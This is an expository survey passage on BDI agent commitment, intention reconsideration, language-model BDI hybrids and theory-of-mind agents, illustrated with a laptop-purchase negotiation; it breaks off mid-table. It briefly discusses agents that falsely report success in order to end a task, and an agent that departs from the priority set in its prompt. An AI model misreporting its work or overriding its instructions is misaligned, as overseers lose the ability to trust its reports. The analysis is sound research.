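Here φ is what the agent intends, such as "the user has this laptop", and ◇φ means that φ becomes true at some point. "Inevitable" means on every branch of the future, and U means "until". The agent therefore keeps the intention until it believes that φ is true. The other two strategies replace BEL(φ) at the end with a weaker condition, where ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and "optional" means on at least one branch:

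Single-minded: BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)

Open-minded: BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)

A single-minded agent can also stop when it no longer believes that φ is possible, and an open-minded agent can also stop when φ is no longer its goal. Suppose the seller is still waiting, but the user writes on Wednesday, "I've decided to use the computers at the library instead." The strategies differ as follows.

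| Strategy | The agent has the laptop | The seller withdraws | The user no longer wants a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Single-minded | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Open-minded | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The single-minded agent buys a laptop that nobody wants, because the user's change of mind doesn't make the purchase impossible. The open-minded agent stops in both the second and third cases, because under the rules of the model it can't have a goal it believes is impossible.

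Under the same rules, an agent that intends to get the laptop must also believe that it can. If the seller withdraws, a blindly committed agent therefore has to reject that news to keep its intention. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff described such an agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments.

The 1991 paper also proves that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe it has succeeded. The proof needs one more assumption, that every agent eventually gives up each intention. A blindly committed agent can do this only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe so. Proving that it has actually succeeded also requires assuming that its beliefs are true. The result suggests that if a language-model agent can end a task only by reporting success, its designers should expect some false reports.

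An agent working on someone's behalf can lose its reason to act while the action is still possible. Cohen and Levesque's logic handles this with a relativized commitment, which the agent may also drop when a specified condition holds. For the laptop agent, the condition would be that the user has cancelled the request. Rao and Georgeff suggest a mixed strategy, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. This suits the laptop agent well, because the agent would stop if the user lost interest, but until then it wouldn't change its plan for a listing that is $5 cheaper.

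Single-minded commitment was enough for the air traffic system at Sydney airport because landing the aircraft would always remain a goal. The part of the system that set the landing order kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. It didn't recalculate when the wind changed if every aircraft could still arrive on time.

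### How often should the agent reconsider?

These strategies define what justifies dropping an intention, but not how often the agent should check whether that justification applies. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where targets appear and vanish and an agent scores by reaching them in time. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time thinking instead of moving, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a target had gone.

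A rough calculation shows why the best rate depends on the speed of change. Suppose an agent checks its plan every n steps, and each check costs c. Events that ruin the plan happen with a small probability λ at each step, and every step the agent then takes on the ruined plan costs ℓ. On average, about n/2 steps pass before the agent notices, so the total cost per step is approximately

c/n + λℓn/2

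which is lowest when n = √(2c / λℓ). If a check costs as much as two wasted steps, and 1% of steps bring a ruinous event, the agent should check every 20 steps. If such events become four times as common, it should check every 10. Cheaper checks also justify more frequent ones, so the best rate for a language-model agent rises as calls to the model get faster and cheaper.

A fixed rate of reconsideration doesn't adjust when some moments are riskier than others. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) gives the agent a function that decides at each cycle whether to reconsider. It estimates how much a revised plan would improve on the next planned action, subtracts the value of the time spent thinking, and reconsiders only if the result is positive. Suppose that going through the new laptop listings takes time worth $3 and has a 10% chance of saving $20. The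 expected saving is $2, so the agent should continue with its plan. If the seller has just written that she may be away on Thursday, much more is at stake, and reconsidering is probably worth $3 of the agent's time.

In Tileworld, this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies, but Schut and Wooldridge assumed that it knew the probabilities of changes in its world and that these probabilities stayed constant. An agent in a real marketplace would have to estimate how often sellers back out, and errors in those estimates would worsen its decisions about when to think.

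### A language model at the edge of the engine

A language model could fill two gaps in the classic systems. First, a rule that responds to withdrawn(X) is useless unless something turns a message like "so sorry, my brother's having it" into that belief. Second, the plan library may contain no plan for what to do next if no programmer thought of sellers who withdraw.

A BDI system can help a language model keep its beliefs up to date. A traditional knowledge base has a "tell" operation, which adds a fact and revises whatever conflicts with it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* points out that language models have no proper equivalent. A fact in the prompt affects only the current query or session, and retraining a model to change one belief is slow and expensive. If the belief is stored outside the model, ordinary code can change it immediately and include the new version in the next call.

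ChatBDI uses the language model only as a translator. The model turns a person's sentence into a formal message, the BDI engine decides what to do, and the model puts the engine's reply into ordinary language. Beliefs, plans and intentions stay symbolic. The engine can reject a badly formed message, but it cannot detect a mistranslation. If the seller writes "Thursday works unless my brother wants it" and the model records only that she agreed to Thursday, the engine will reason correctly from a false belief.

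NatBDI (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) stores beliefs and plans as sentences. A plan may begin "IF your task is to get the metal pot", and a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference) decides whether the agent's beliefs satisfy that condition. The BDI cycle and the hand-written plans remain fixed, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over when no plan applies. Each of the model's judgements can be wrong. For example, if a plan requires an available laptop, the model might accept "It should still be available" as satisfying the condition, even though it is weak support. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) object in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* that a plan written for a metal pot does not carry over to a similar task with another object.

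Another way to combine the two is to give the language model a formal description of beliefs, desires and intentions. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) specifies how these relate to one another and examines how the specification affects the coherence and consistency of a language model's inferences. A model that reasons consistently about intentions might still abandon its own, so testing its inferences can't show whether an agent keeps its commitments.

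### Plans that nobody wrote in advance

Battistini uses a language model to fill the second gap. When an AgentSpeak agent has no suitable plan for an event, the system prompts the model to write one. The prompt describes the agent's current state, goals and available actions. The system then reads the reply, adds any new plans to the agent, and continues the usual loop.

The event handling, the choice among plans and the stack of intentions remain symbolic. A parser checks the reply's format, but it can't check that the plan will work. AgentSpeak doesn't record what an action requires or changes, so the model has to infer this from names and any descriptions the programmer added. If an action called "reserve" also charges the user's card, the model may well put it too early in a plan. The resulting rule would still be valid AgentSpeak, and the agent might use it again.

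Battistini tested the method on a simulated robot exploring a grid, with models from 2025 that included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts without hints produced few working plans, one of them from Claude Sonnet 4. Few of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers worked, but one of those received the highest score from the language model that graded the plans, which was also Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models now exist, but we can't infer how well they write AgentSpeak plans from how well they solve the planning puzzles in the previous section, because those puzzles state exactly what each action does.

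A classical planner avoids the problem of unreliable steps. In *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2024), Puerta Merino and Sabater-Mir let the model choose only the goal. Ordinary code converts the state of a simulated world into a list of possible goals and a formal planning problem. The model reads a list of the agent's perceptions and picks one of the goals, and the planner finds actions that achieve it. The plan is sound if the formal problem describes the world accurately. The remaining errors come from an inaccurate description, a useful goal missing from the list, or a poor choice by the model.

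Puerta Merino and Sabater-Mir tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in scenes with a burning car and a person trapped inside. A firefighter agent told to prioritize saving people always went to the person, while one told to prioritize fires usually fought the fire but sometimes rescued the person instead. They attribute these exceptions to common sense from the model's training, which the prompt influenced but didn't override. That may be welcome in a rescue, but it shows that an agent won't always follow a priority written in its prompt.

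This design has little commitment in Bratman's sense. The model chooses the goal again whenever the agent perceives something new, and the planner makes a new plan whenever the goal or the formal problem changes. In Kinny and Georgeff's terms, the agent is very cautious. The laptop agent, for example, would choose its goal again each time it saw a new listing.

### A model inside every stage

In the design by Lawton and colleagues, the model does much more. It extracts beliefs and a desire from the user's question, turns the desire into an intention, picks a plan from a library or writes a new one, and carries out the steps with tools such as web search. The surrounding code stores the results, runs the steps in order, and checks whether each succeeded.

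That decision depends on a condition attached to each step, which the code checks separately from the model's own report. If the condition fails, the agent chooses or writes another plan, keeping the beliefs it has gathered so far. The model has information about how the code will use its output, so it usually writes conditions that are easy to check. About 90% have a form such as "ground_belief(denominator) is known", which the code tests by looking for a belief with that name. A logic program or a language model checks the rest.

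The simple check is easy to run, but it confirms only that the agent has stored something called "denominator", not that the value is right. One test question asked how long Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his marathon pace. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of his pace and answered 0.00036 hours, when the expected answer was 17 thousand hours. If the agent stores the speed of light under the expected name, the check still passes. The check also failed when a step stored its result under an unexpected name, which left later steps waiting for a belief that never appeared.

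The main loop runs until the agent satisfies its intention or reaches a maximum number of cycles. It does not separately test whether the intention has become impossible or the user has lost interest. This amounts to blind commitment with a cycle limit, which does little harm when the task is to answer one question. A purchasing agent would need both tests. Lawton and colleagues plan to add points where a person must approve an action, which could provide one of them.

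### What has been measured

Controlled comparisons with a plain chain-of-thought or ReAct agent are scarce. Lawton and colleagues report that in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, NatBDI with 13 hand-written plans substantially outperformed reinforcement learning alone and reached 98% on some subtasks. That comparison shows the value of good plans, but a ReAct agent with the same plans in its prompt might also have improved. Puerta Merino and Sabater-Mir ran no baseline and judged their agents by whether the behaviour looked plausible.

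Lawton and colleagues tested their agent on 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning and tool use. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the agent answered five correctly (9.4%). People get about 95% on this level, and early GPT-4 agents with plugins got about 30%. We can't isolate the effect of BDI from these figures, because the models and tools differ. Lawton and colleagues blame most of the failures on unreliable web searches and poor tool use, and say the score isn't an accurate measure of BDI. They did not run a ReAct agent with Qwen3-8B, although their test program accepts any agent with the same interface.

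An agent that started with a library of 52 plans from previous runs also answered five questions correctly. On the Kipchoge question, the stored plan led the agent to the right quantities and an answer of 16.95, which the exact-match scoring marked as wrong. So the plans improved the reasoning in at least one case, but 53 questions are too few to detect a modest overall gain. A version with three attempts at each question got seven right, but six of those came in the first round, so only one question is evidence that repeated attempts help.

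Lawton and colleagues argue that a structure like theirs is necessary because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 30 steps without error only about 4% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but errors accumulate this way only if the agent never repairs a mistake. Agents in ordinary loops now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so the figure can't be a general limit on agents without BDI. A fair test would run the same model with and without stored intentions, using the same tools and a similar amount of computation. An experiment that switches internal beliefs and theory of mind on and off separately is closer to that test than any of the results above.

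### Do headings in a prompt commit the agent?

The simplest way to combine BDI with a language model is to structure the prompt around beliefs, desires and intentions, with no symbolic engine. Jang and colleagues proposed a prompt of this kind in 2023. In such a design, the model fills in a heading for each and then chooses an action. For the laptop agent, the text under "Intention" might be "collect the laptop on Thursday". Nothing checks this text unless the harness does. On Wednesday the model can write a different intention without mentioning the change.

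The heading may still have an effect. If Tuesday's intention remains in the prompt, the model bases its next thought partly on it, which probably makes the model more likely to continue with the plan. Reconsidering mostly just takes time for a classic BDI agent, but each new thought could also lead a language-model agent to abandon the plan for a bad reason. If the chance of that were 1% per step and independent each time, the agent would abandon a good plan at least once in 50 steps about 40% of the time.

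A model may also keep to a plan without any headings. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff say that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have a separate data structure for each. By that standard, commitment depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent without headings reliably ignores the $575 listing and stops when the seller withdraws. It is more committed than an agent that fills in the "Intention" heading at every step with whatever looks best at the time. Headings supply the vocabulary of commitment, but only a test with such distractions and interruptions can show whether they also produce the behaviour.

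Designers who want to guarantee commitment have to put it in code. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the model propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules in the architecture determine when to adopt, monitor and revise them. Once the agent adopts an intention, it proceeds through checked steps unless a specified trigger occurs, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk. In the laptop case, the harness might withhold new listings from the model and reopen the decision only if the seller withdraws, the price changes, the deadline is at risk or the user sends a message.

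With a fixed list of triggers, somebody has to foresee what matters, which is the old weakness of BDI systems. A warning that the seller's photographs come from another website is an excellent reason to stop, but it may fit none of the triggers. A language model is much better than a fixed list at recognizing such unexpected reasons. One compromise is to let the model request reconsideration at any time, but require it to name the new fact that justifies the request. This would allow reconsideration after the warning about the photographs, but not after the model finds a slightly cheaper listing.

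The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* warns against "eliminativism", the tendency to discard ideas such as belief and intention once a model performs well without them. It accepts that agents built directly on machine learning can perform remarkably well, but its main concern is that they are harder to engineer properly. This engineering problem is a more convincing argument for BDI than the claim that language models can't stay on task without it. When an intention exists only as a tendency in a model's output, cancelling it depends on the model responding correctly to the user's request. If the harness stores the goal, it can delete the goal when the user cancels and then refuse any payment that no remaining goal supports, whatever the model writes next.

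## How does an agent plan around another mind?

The laptop agent can spend up to $600, but how much it should offer depends on things only the seller knows. Like most theory-of-mind agents, it infers her hidden state, such as her beliefs, goals or strategy, from her behaviour. It then predicts how she would respond to each action it could take and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. If she doesn't respond as predicted, it revises the inference.

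In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) write this cycle as a chain for a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Each round, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins if the actions match, and otherwise the hider wins.

h_t → q̂_t → BR(q̂_t) → a_t → r_t

The player uses the history h_t to forecast the probability q̂_t that the opponent will choose action 1. BR is the best response to that forecast, a_t is the action the player takes, and r_t is the reward. The round is then added to the history. If the forecast is 70%, a seeker should choose action 1 and a hider should choose the other action.

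The opponent's hidden state isn't in the chain because a player could forecast the opponent's moves by counting past ones. Inferring that state is most useful when there are few past moves to count. For example, a buyer who hasn't yet made the laptop seller an offer has no record of how she responds to their offers. But her other actions are evidence of whether she is hurried or patient, because the two kinds of seller would take those actions at different rates.

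### The seller's price cut

Planning takes a goal and produces actions that achieve it. Inverse planning, as *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) puts it, infers the goal from the plan. The method, which *AutoToM* (2025) credits to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009, relies on Bayes' rule:

P(m | a) = P(a | m) × P(m) / Σ_m′ P(a | m′) × P(m′)

Here m is a possible mental state and a is the observed action. P(m) is the prior, the probability of the state before the observer sees the action. P(a | m) is the likelihood, the probability that someone in that state would take that action. P(m | a) is the posterior, the probability of the state after the observer sees the action.

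Suppose the seller is equally likely to be hurried or patient, and she cuts her price a day after listing the laptop. A hurried seller makes such a quick cut with probability 0.6, and a patient one with probability 0.2. Then

P(hurried | cut) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

The agent still has to turn this into an offer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives the standard rule for an assistant that recommends flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. The assistant works out how good each option o would be under each possible state, and weights the results by its current belief:

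EU(o) = Σ_m P(m) × U(o, m)

EU stands for expected utility. If the laptop is worth $620 to the buyer and a refusal ends the negotiation, then U is the buyer's gain ($620 minus the offer) multiplied by the probability that this type of seller accepts.

| Offer | Gain if she accepts | Chance if hurried | Chance if patient | Expected gain before the cut | Expected gain after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
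| $520 | $100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $45.00 | $62.50 |
| $560 | $60 | 0.95 | 0.7 | $49.50 | $53.25 |

The agent should offer $560 before the price cut and $520 after it. The two offers are equally good when the probability that she is hurried is about 0.58, so evidence that raised this probability only from 0.50 to 0.55 would not have changed the choice.

The agent will see a quick cut 40% of the time, and it then gains $9.25 by switching to $520. If there is no cut, it stays with $560. Watching for a cut is therefore worth 0.4 × $9.25 = $3.70 on average. An agent that spends more than that on model calls to interpret the seller loses money.

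Now suppose the agent offers $520 and she refuses. A hurried seller refuses this offer 20% of the time and a patient one 90%, so the probability that she is hurried falls from 0.75 to 0.40. If she is still willing to talk, $560 is a better guess than another low offer. (She may also have drawn conclusions about the buyer from the first offer, in which case the agent needs a higher order of theory of mind.)

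### From numbers to sentences

In this example, somebody had to supply both types of seller and every probability. A language model can write its own hypotheses about a stranger in ordinary sentences and guess how likely an action would be if each were true.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) follows the equation closely. A language model tracks a simulated person walking towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed. It writes hypotheses about the person's preferences. Then, in a separate call for each hypothesis, it estimates how likely the person's move would be if that hypothesis were true. *AutoToM* automates the choice of which mental variables to include in the model of the person, and adjusts that choice as needed.

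Other agents approximate the arithmetic more loosely, and some instead learn through training to infer private information. Agents that use the looser approximations can still test their hypotheses, provided they remember what happened. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents playing long sessions of poker built up models of their opponents when they had a persistent memory, but showed no sign of doing so in any run without it.

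### Hypothetical Minds

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) replace the probabilities with a running score. They tested their agent in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated multiplayer worlds, mostly using a late-2023 version of GPT-4. In one world, Running With Scissors, two players walk around a map, collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors, and then duel.

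The opponent's resources are hidden, so after each duel the agent first works out what the opponent must have played, given its own resources and the reward. It then checks the predictions that its five best hypotheses had made. A hypothesis might be "the opponent plays whatever beats my last move". A correct prediction earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = −1, and the value V of the hypothesis moves part of the way towards r:

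V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

A hypothesis counts as validated while its value is above 0.7. If no hypothesis is validated, the model writes a new one from a prompt that includes the record of past duels and its best earlier hypotheses. Finally, the model predicts the opponent's next move and chooses a counter, which another module breaks down into movements on the map.

A hypothesis that starts at a value of 0 rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 over four correct predictions in a row, so the fourth one validates it. One wrong prediction cuts even the maximum value of 1 to 0.4, which reopens the search. In Kinny and Georgeff's terms for BDI agents, this agent is very cautious about its view of the opponent.

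Hypothetical Minds also uses its score differently from a posterior. It acts on one hypothesis, while the calculation for the seller averaged over both. If the probability that she is hurried were 0.55, an agent that assumed she was hurried would offer $520, but one that averaged over both hypotheses would offer $560.

Cross and colleagues compared the agent with three others built on GPT-4 and with two trained by reinforcement learning, one of which is OPRE. PlanReAct is the closest comparison because it also writes a high-level plan but has no theory-of-mind module. Reflexion evaluates its own past plans. The figures below are average rewards over a selection of the 30 scenarios, with five episodes each for the language-model agents.

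| Scenario | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, always plays rock | 50.5 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 |
| Running With Scissors, counters the last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | −3.5 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Cooking with a skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 292.6 | 225.4 | 21.5 |
| Cooking with a partner who never helps | 426.8 | 292.6 | 398.1 | 383.7 | 62.0 |
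| Prisoner's dilemma, partner copies the last move | 52.5 | 42.2 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner usually cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 102.5 |

Hypothetical Minds had the highest average score in all nine two-player Running With Scissors scenarios, all three cooking scenarios, and six of the eight scenarios with seven opponents. When cooking, its lead was much larger with a skilled partner than with one who never moved. This is consistent with it making use of the partner, although in the cooking scenarios it also had a step borrowed from Reflexion that checked whether its last plan had worked, which may also have helped.

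The results differed in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Hypothetical Minds beat the other language-model agents in five of the ten scenarios, but beat all the other agents in only two. Its average score was 40.8, compared with 39.2 for ReAct and 48.8 for OPRE. Cross and colleagues point out that simple fixed strategies can do well in this game without identifying the partner's strategy, and suggest that OPRE was also better at collecting resources. Hypothetical Minds often found a good hypothesis but then collected a resource from across the map when the same resource was available nearby.

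The theory-of-mind module was also tested with parts removed in the game Running With Scissors. Splitting the reasoning about the opponent into separate calls worked better than doing it all in one. Scoring old hypotheses and keeping the best helped further, and the agent then averaged a reward of more than 10 in every scenario. Letting the model refine its best hypotheses was particularly useful against the opponent that counters the last move. A version that kept the scoring and refinement but dropped the prompts about the opponent's mind did very well against adaptive opponents but struggled against fixed ones.

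So part of the benefit comes from remembering which guesses have worked, and that would help as much with a broken machine as with an opponent. Extra computation could also explain some of it. An episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 with Hypothetical Minds and $4 with PlanReAct. But within Hypothetical Minds, the most expensive episodes tended to have worse results. The module makes eight calls at a time while it is searching for a hypothesis and only two once it has validated one, so the expensive episodes were usually those in which it hadn't found one.

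### Reading a conversation partner

*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the cycle to conversation, where a partner can say anything instead of choosing from three moves as in a duel. One agent receives a belief, a desire and an intention, which a model has derived from a dialogue in an existing dataset, and speaks accordingly. A second agent tries to infer them.

The second agent keeps three candidate sets, each with a confidence, and the confidences add up to 100%. For the laptop seller, the set with the highest confidence might be that she believes prices are about to fall, wants cash this week, and intends to take the next fair offer. The agent uses that set to predict her next message. When the real message arrives, another model scores how similar it is to the prediction, from 0 to 1.

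The agent then performs what Yang and colleagues call counterfactual reflection. It supposes that its inferred set is wrong, drafts a reply on that basis, and compares this draft with the real message too. It uses the result to decide whether to revise. A revision can add a set, delete one, or move confidence from one to another.

Both the confidences and the similarity score are crude. The prompt forbids equal confidences, so the agent can't record that it has no idea whether the seller is hurried or patient. The similarity score may miss what matters in a negotiation, since "I can do $520" and "I can't do $520" have nearly the same wording.

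Yang and colleagues tested the agent on conversations where one party wants empathy and on conversations where one party tries to persuade the other to donate money. With GPT-4, the share of successful dialogues rose from 43% without theory of mind to 55% with the full method on empathy, and from 45% to 55% on persuasion. With GPT-3.5, it rose from 41% to 53% on empathy and from 38% to 44% on persuasion. The counterfactual step seems to matter, because GPT-4 with ordinary reflection succeeded in only 41% of persuasion dialogues, below the 45% baseline. But if each figure is based on 100 dialogues, the standard error of a difference is about 7 percentage points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

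A bigger problem is that a dialogue counted as a success if the first agent decided, within ten turns, that the second had understood its belief, desire and intention, even if nobody donated anything. The first agent's judgements of whether it had been understood also matched those of human annotators poorly, with a precision between 0.26 and 0.38 for GPT-4 on persuasion. The experiment shows that an agent that tracks mental states can more often make another agent report being understood, but not that it can more often persuade that agent.

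### A hypothesis that nobody proposed

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses the agent considers. If the true one is missing, the others share its probability, and the agent can become confident in something false. Suppose one seller in five has a failing battery, and such sellers make a quick price cut with probability 0.9. The rest are hurried or patient in equal numbers, as before. After a quick cut, the probability that the seller is hurried is 0.48 instead of 0.75, and the probability that the battery is failing is 0.36. The agent should then ask about the battery before it makes any offer.

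Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, found that the main weakness of the Hypothetical Minds agent at ordinary rock-paper-scissors was coming up with the right hypothesis about its opponent. Using GPT-4o, the agent played seven bots that each followed a rule 90% of the time. It won 74% to 77% of rounds against most of the bots with simple rules, while a ReAct agent won 14% to 50% against the same bots. Against the bot with the most complex rule, both Hypothetical Minds and people did no better than chance. But when the researchers described each bot's rule to the agent, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven, so it could predict and respond well enough once it had the right hypothesis. Prompting it to consider new kinds of hypotheses solved the problem, but sampling more of the same kind didn't.

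A wrong hypothesis can be worse than none. One bot repeated the player's previous move, but the agent often concluded that the bot was playing whatever would beat that move. Suppose the agent has just played rock. It expects paper, so it plays scissors and loses to the bot's rock. A player choosing at random would win a third of the time, but the agent loses whenever the bot follows its rule. The scoring exposes the mistake, but when no hypothesis has passed the threshold, the agent still acts on its latest one. Playing at random would have been a safer default. GPT-4o did better against this bot when it answered without written reasoning, and the full agent also did well with Llama 3 in place of GPT-4o.

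Stronger models still have this difficulty. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 recorded games of hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. The model chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief. When given the true belief, it chose the best action in 52 of 54. In a larger test, its belief estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. These games have only two actions and no conversation, so the model had little evidence besides the moves. A seller's messages might give it more.

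### How much should one action count?

The likelihoods are easy to get wrong, because they describe what people would do in situations that the agent may never have seen. Inverse planning usually derives them from an assumption of approximate rationality. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a common version, in which the probability of action a for somebody with goal g grows with how well the action serves the goal:

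P(a | g) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, g))

Q measures how well the action serves the goal, and β sets how reliably people choose the better action. At β = 0 they act at random, so their actions reveal nothing about their goals.

The conclusion can depend heavily on β. If a hurried seller cuts her price with probability 0.6 and a patient one with probability 0.2, their odds of cutting are 1.5 to 1 and 1 to 4. Doubling β squares these odds, so the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.06. The same price cut then raises the probability that the seller is hurried to 0.92 instead of 0.75. An agent that overestimates how carefully sellers think will infer too much from their actions.

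Language models also make errors when they update their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely. But in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models of all sizes departed from it in predictable ways, even when prompted to follow it.

The errors can grow over a long interaction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, read the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B from their hidden states during repeated games. At first, the models updated these beliefs fairly closely in line with Bayes' rule. By round 10 of a simple two-action game, the correlation between their updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and Llama was updating too little.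 The first and latest moves were also easier to read from Llama's hidden states than those in between. If the laptop agent moved its log-odds only a quarter as far as it should after the price cut, it would put the probability of a hurried seller at 0.57 and stay with the $560 offer.

### Partners who change

Bayes' rule with a fixed hidden state has the opposite fault, because the agent's belief becomes too hard to change. If ten observations have each favoured "hurried" by 3 to 1, the agent needs ten equally strong observations against it to get back to even odds. That is correct if the seller's situation hasn't changed. But if she sold her other laptop yesterday and no longer needs the money, the agent will keep wrongly treating her as hurried for a long time.

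Hypothetical Minds adapts to changes in another agent's behavior by giving older rounds less weight. With a learning rate of 0.3, everything that happened more than five rounds ago contributes only about 17% of a hypothesis's value. However, this also makes it react to random deviations. Against a bot that breaks its own rule 10% of the time, a correct hypothesis will lose its validation about once every ten rounds.

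In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) describe an agent designed to tell accidents from real changes in what its partner is doing. The agent cooks with an unfamiliar partner in a simulated kitchen and keeps a posterior over the partner's current task, such as fetching a dish. Before each update, it checks how likely the partner's latest actions were under the old estimate, because the new estimate may already have shifted to make those actions unsurprising. The agent interrupts its own task only if the actions were very unlikely, the old estimate was stable and confident, and the agent hasn't interrupted itself recently.

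This is a rule for reconsidering an intention, like those for BDI agents, except that another person's behaviour triggers it. Agents that replanned at fixed intervals or after set events could earn similar rewards, but they replanned more than 100 times per episode, roughly a hundred times as often, so the method mainly saves computation. The agent can't see how its partner chooses movements, so it estimates how likely it would have been to move that way itself. If a partner fetches dishes by an unusual route, the agent may wrongly infer that the partner has changed plans.

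Adapting quickly to another player isn't always best for both sides. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), ten people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that switched strategy partway through. They adapted more slowly than the best language model but cooperated more in the long run.

### One action, several explanations

Even with a complete list of candidates and accurate likelihoods, the evidence may not show which candidate is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this a central difficulty in inferring preferences, because different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a seller who has read that the new model is cheaper and a seller who needs the money would each cut the price with probability 0.6. Seeing a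 cut then leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged, as would seeing any number of similar cuts.

The agent can sometimes get around this by choosing what to observe. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that if someone acts optimally, watching them in the right set of situations removes every ambiguity about their goals that could affect their choices. The laptop agent could offer to collect tonight in exchange for $20 off. That would appeal to a seller who needs cash quickly, but much less to one who has only changed her idea of a fair price. *RevengeBench* (2026) makes this kind of test easier by requiring a model to write its hypothesis about an opponent as a program, which it can run to predict what the opponent will do next.

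However, people don't always act optimally. A seller who rejects a good offer may want more money, or she may have misread the message. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that without some assumption about how rational a person is, we may not be able to infer what they want, even if we watch them in many situations and prefer the simplest explanation. Every agent in this section makes such an assumption, usually implicitly, when it estimates how likely an action is.

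How much the ambiguity matters depends on the decision. In hide-and-seek, the best move is the same for every forecast above 50%, so a player can win with a poor model of the opponent. Xie and colleagues also constructed opponents that were equally likely to take each action now but would update differently after the next round, so a player could treat them alike for one move but not for the whole game. The laptop agent needn't know why the seller cut her price if $520 is the best offer under every explanation it still considers plausible. If she refuses, it does need to know why she cut the price in order to decide whether to wait until Thursday or raise the offer.

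## Do language models act on what they infer about other minds?

The agents in the previous section infer somebody's mental state, predict what that person will do, and choose an action based on that prediction. Most tests of theory of mind cover only the first step. The model reads a story and answers a question about what a character believes. A model can pass such a test and still fail at the later steps. Suppose again that the price of new laptops has fallen and the seller hasn't heard. An agent might correctly say that she doesn't know, then offer her $500 as if she did.

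Recognition means naming another's mental state correctly, and application means using it to predict behaviour or to act. *Position* (2024) calls recognition "literal" theory of mind and application "functional" theory of mind. A person who notices that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors only ever plays rock will predict rock and play paper. Plaat and colleagues write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that language models are less consistent, and that what they predict in words is not a reliable guide to what they then do.

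One reason is that a test question such as "Does she know about the price cut?" points the model to the one fact that matters. An agent writing an offer has no such question, so it has to pick out that fact from the rest of the prompt and then work out what it implies for the offer.

### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and asked three questions about each. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are:

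1. Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question tests recognition and the other two test application. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

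| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
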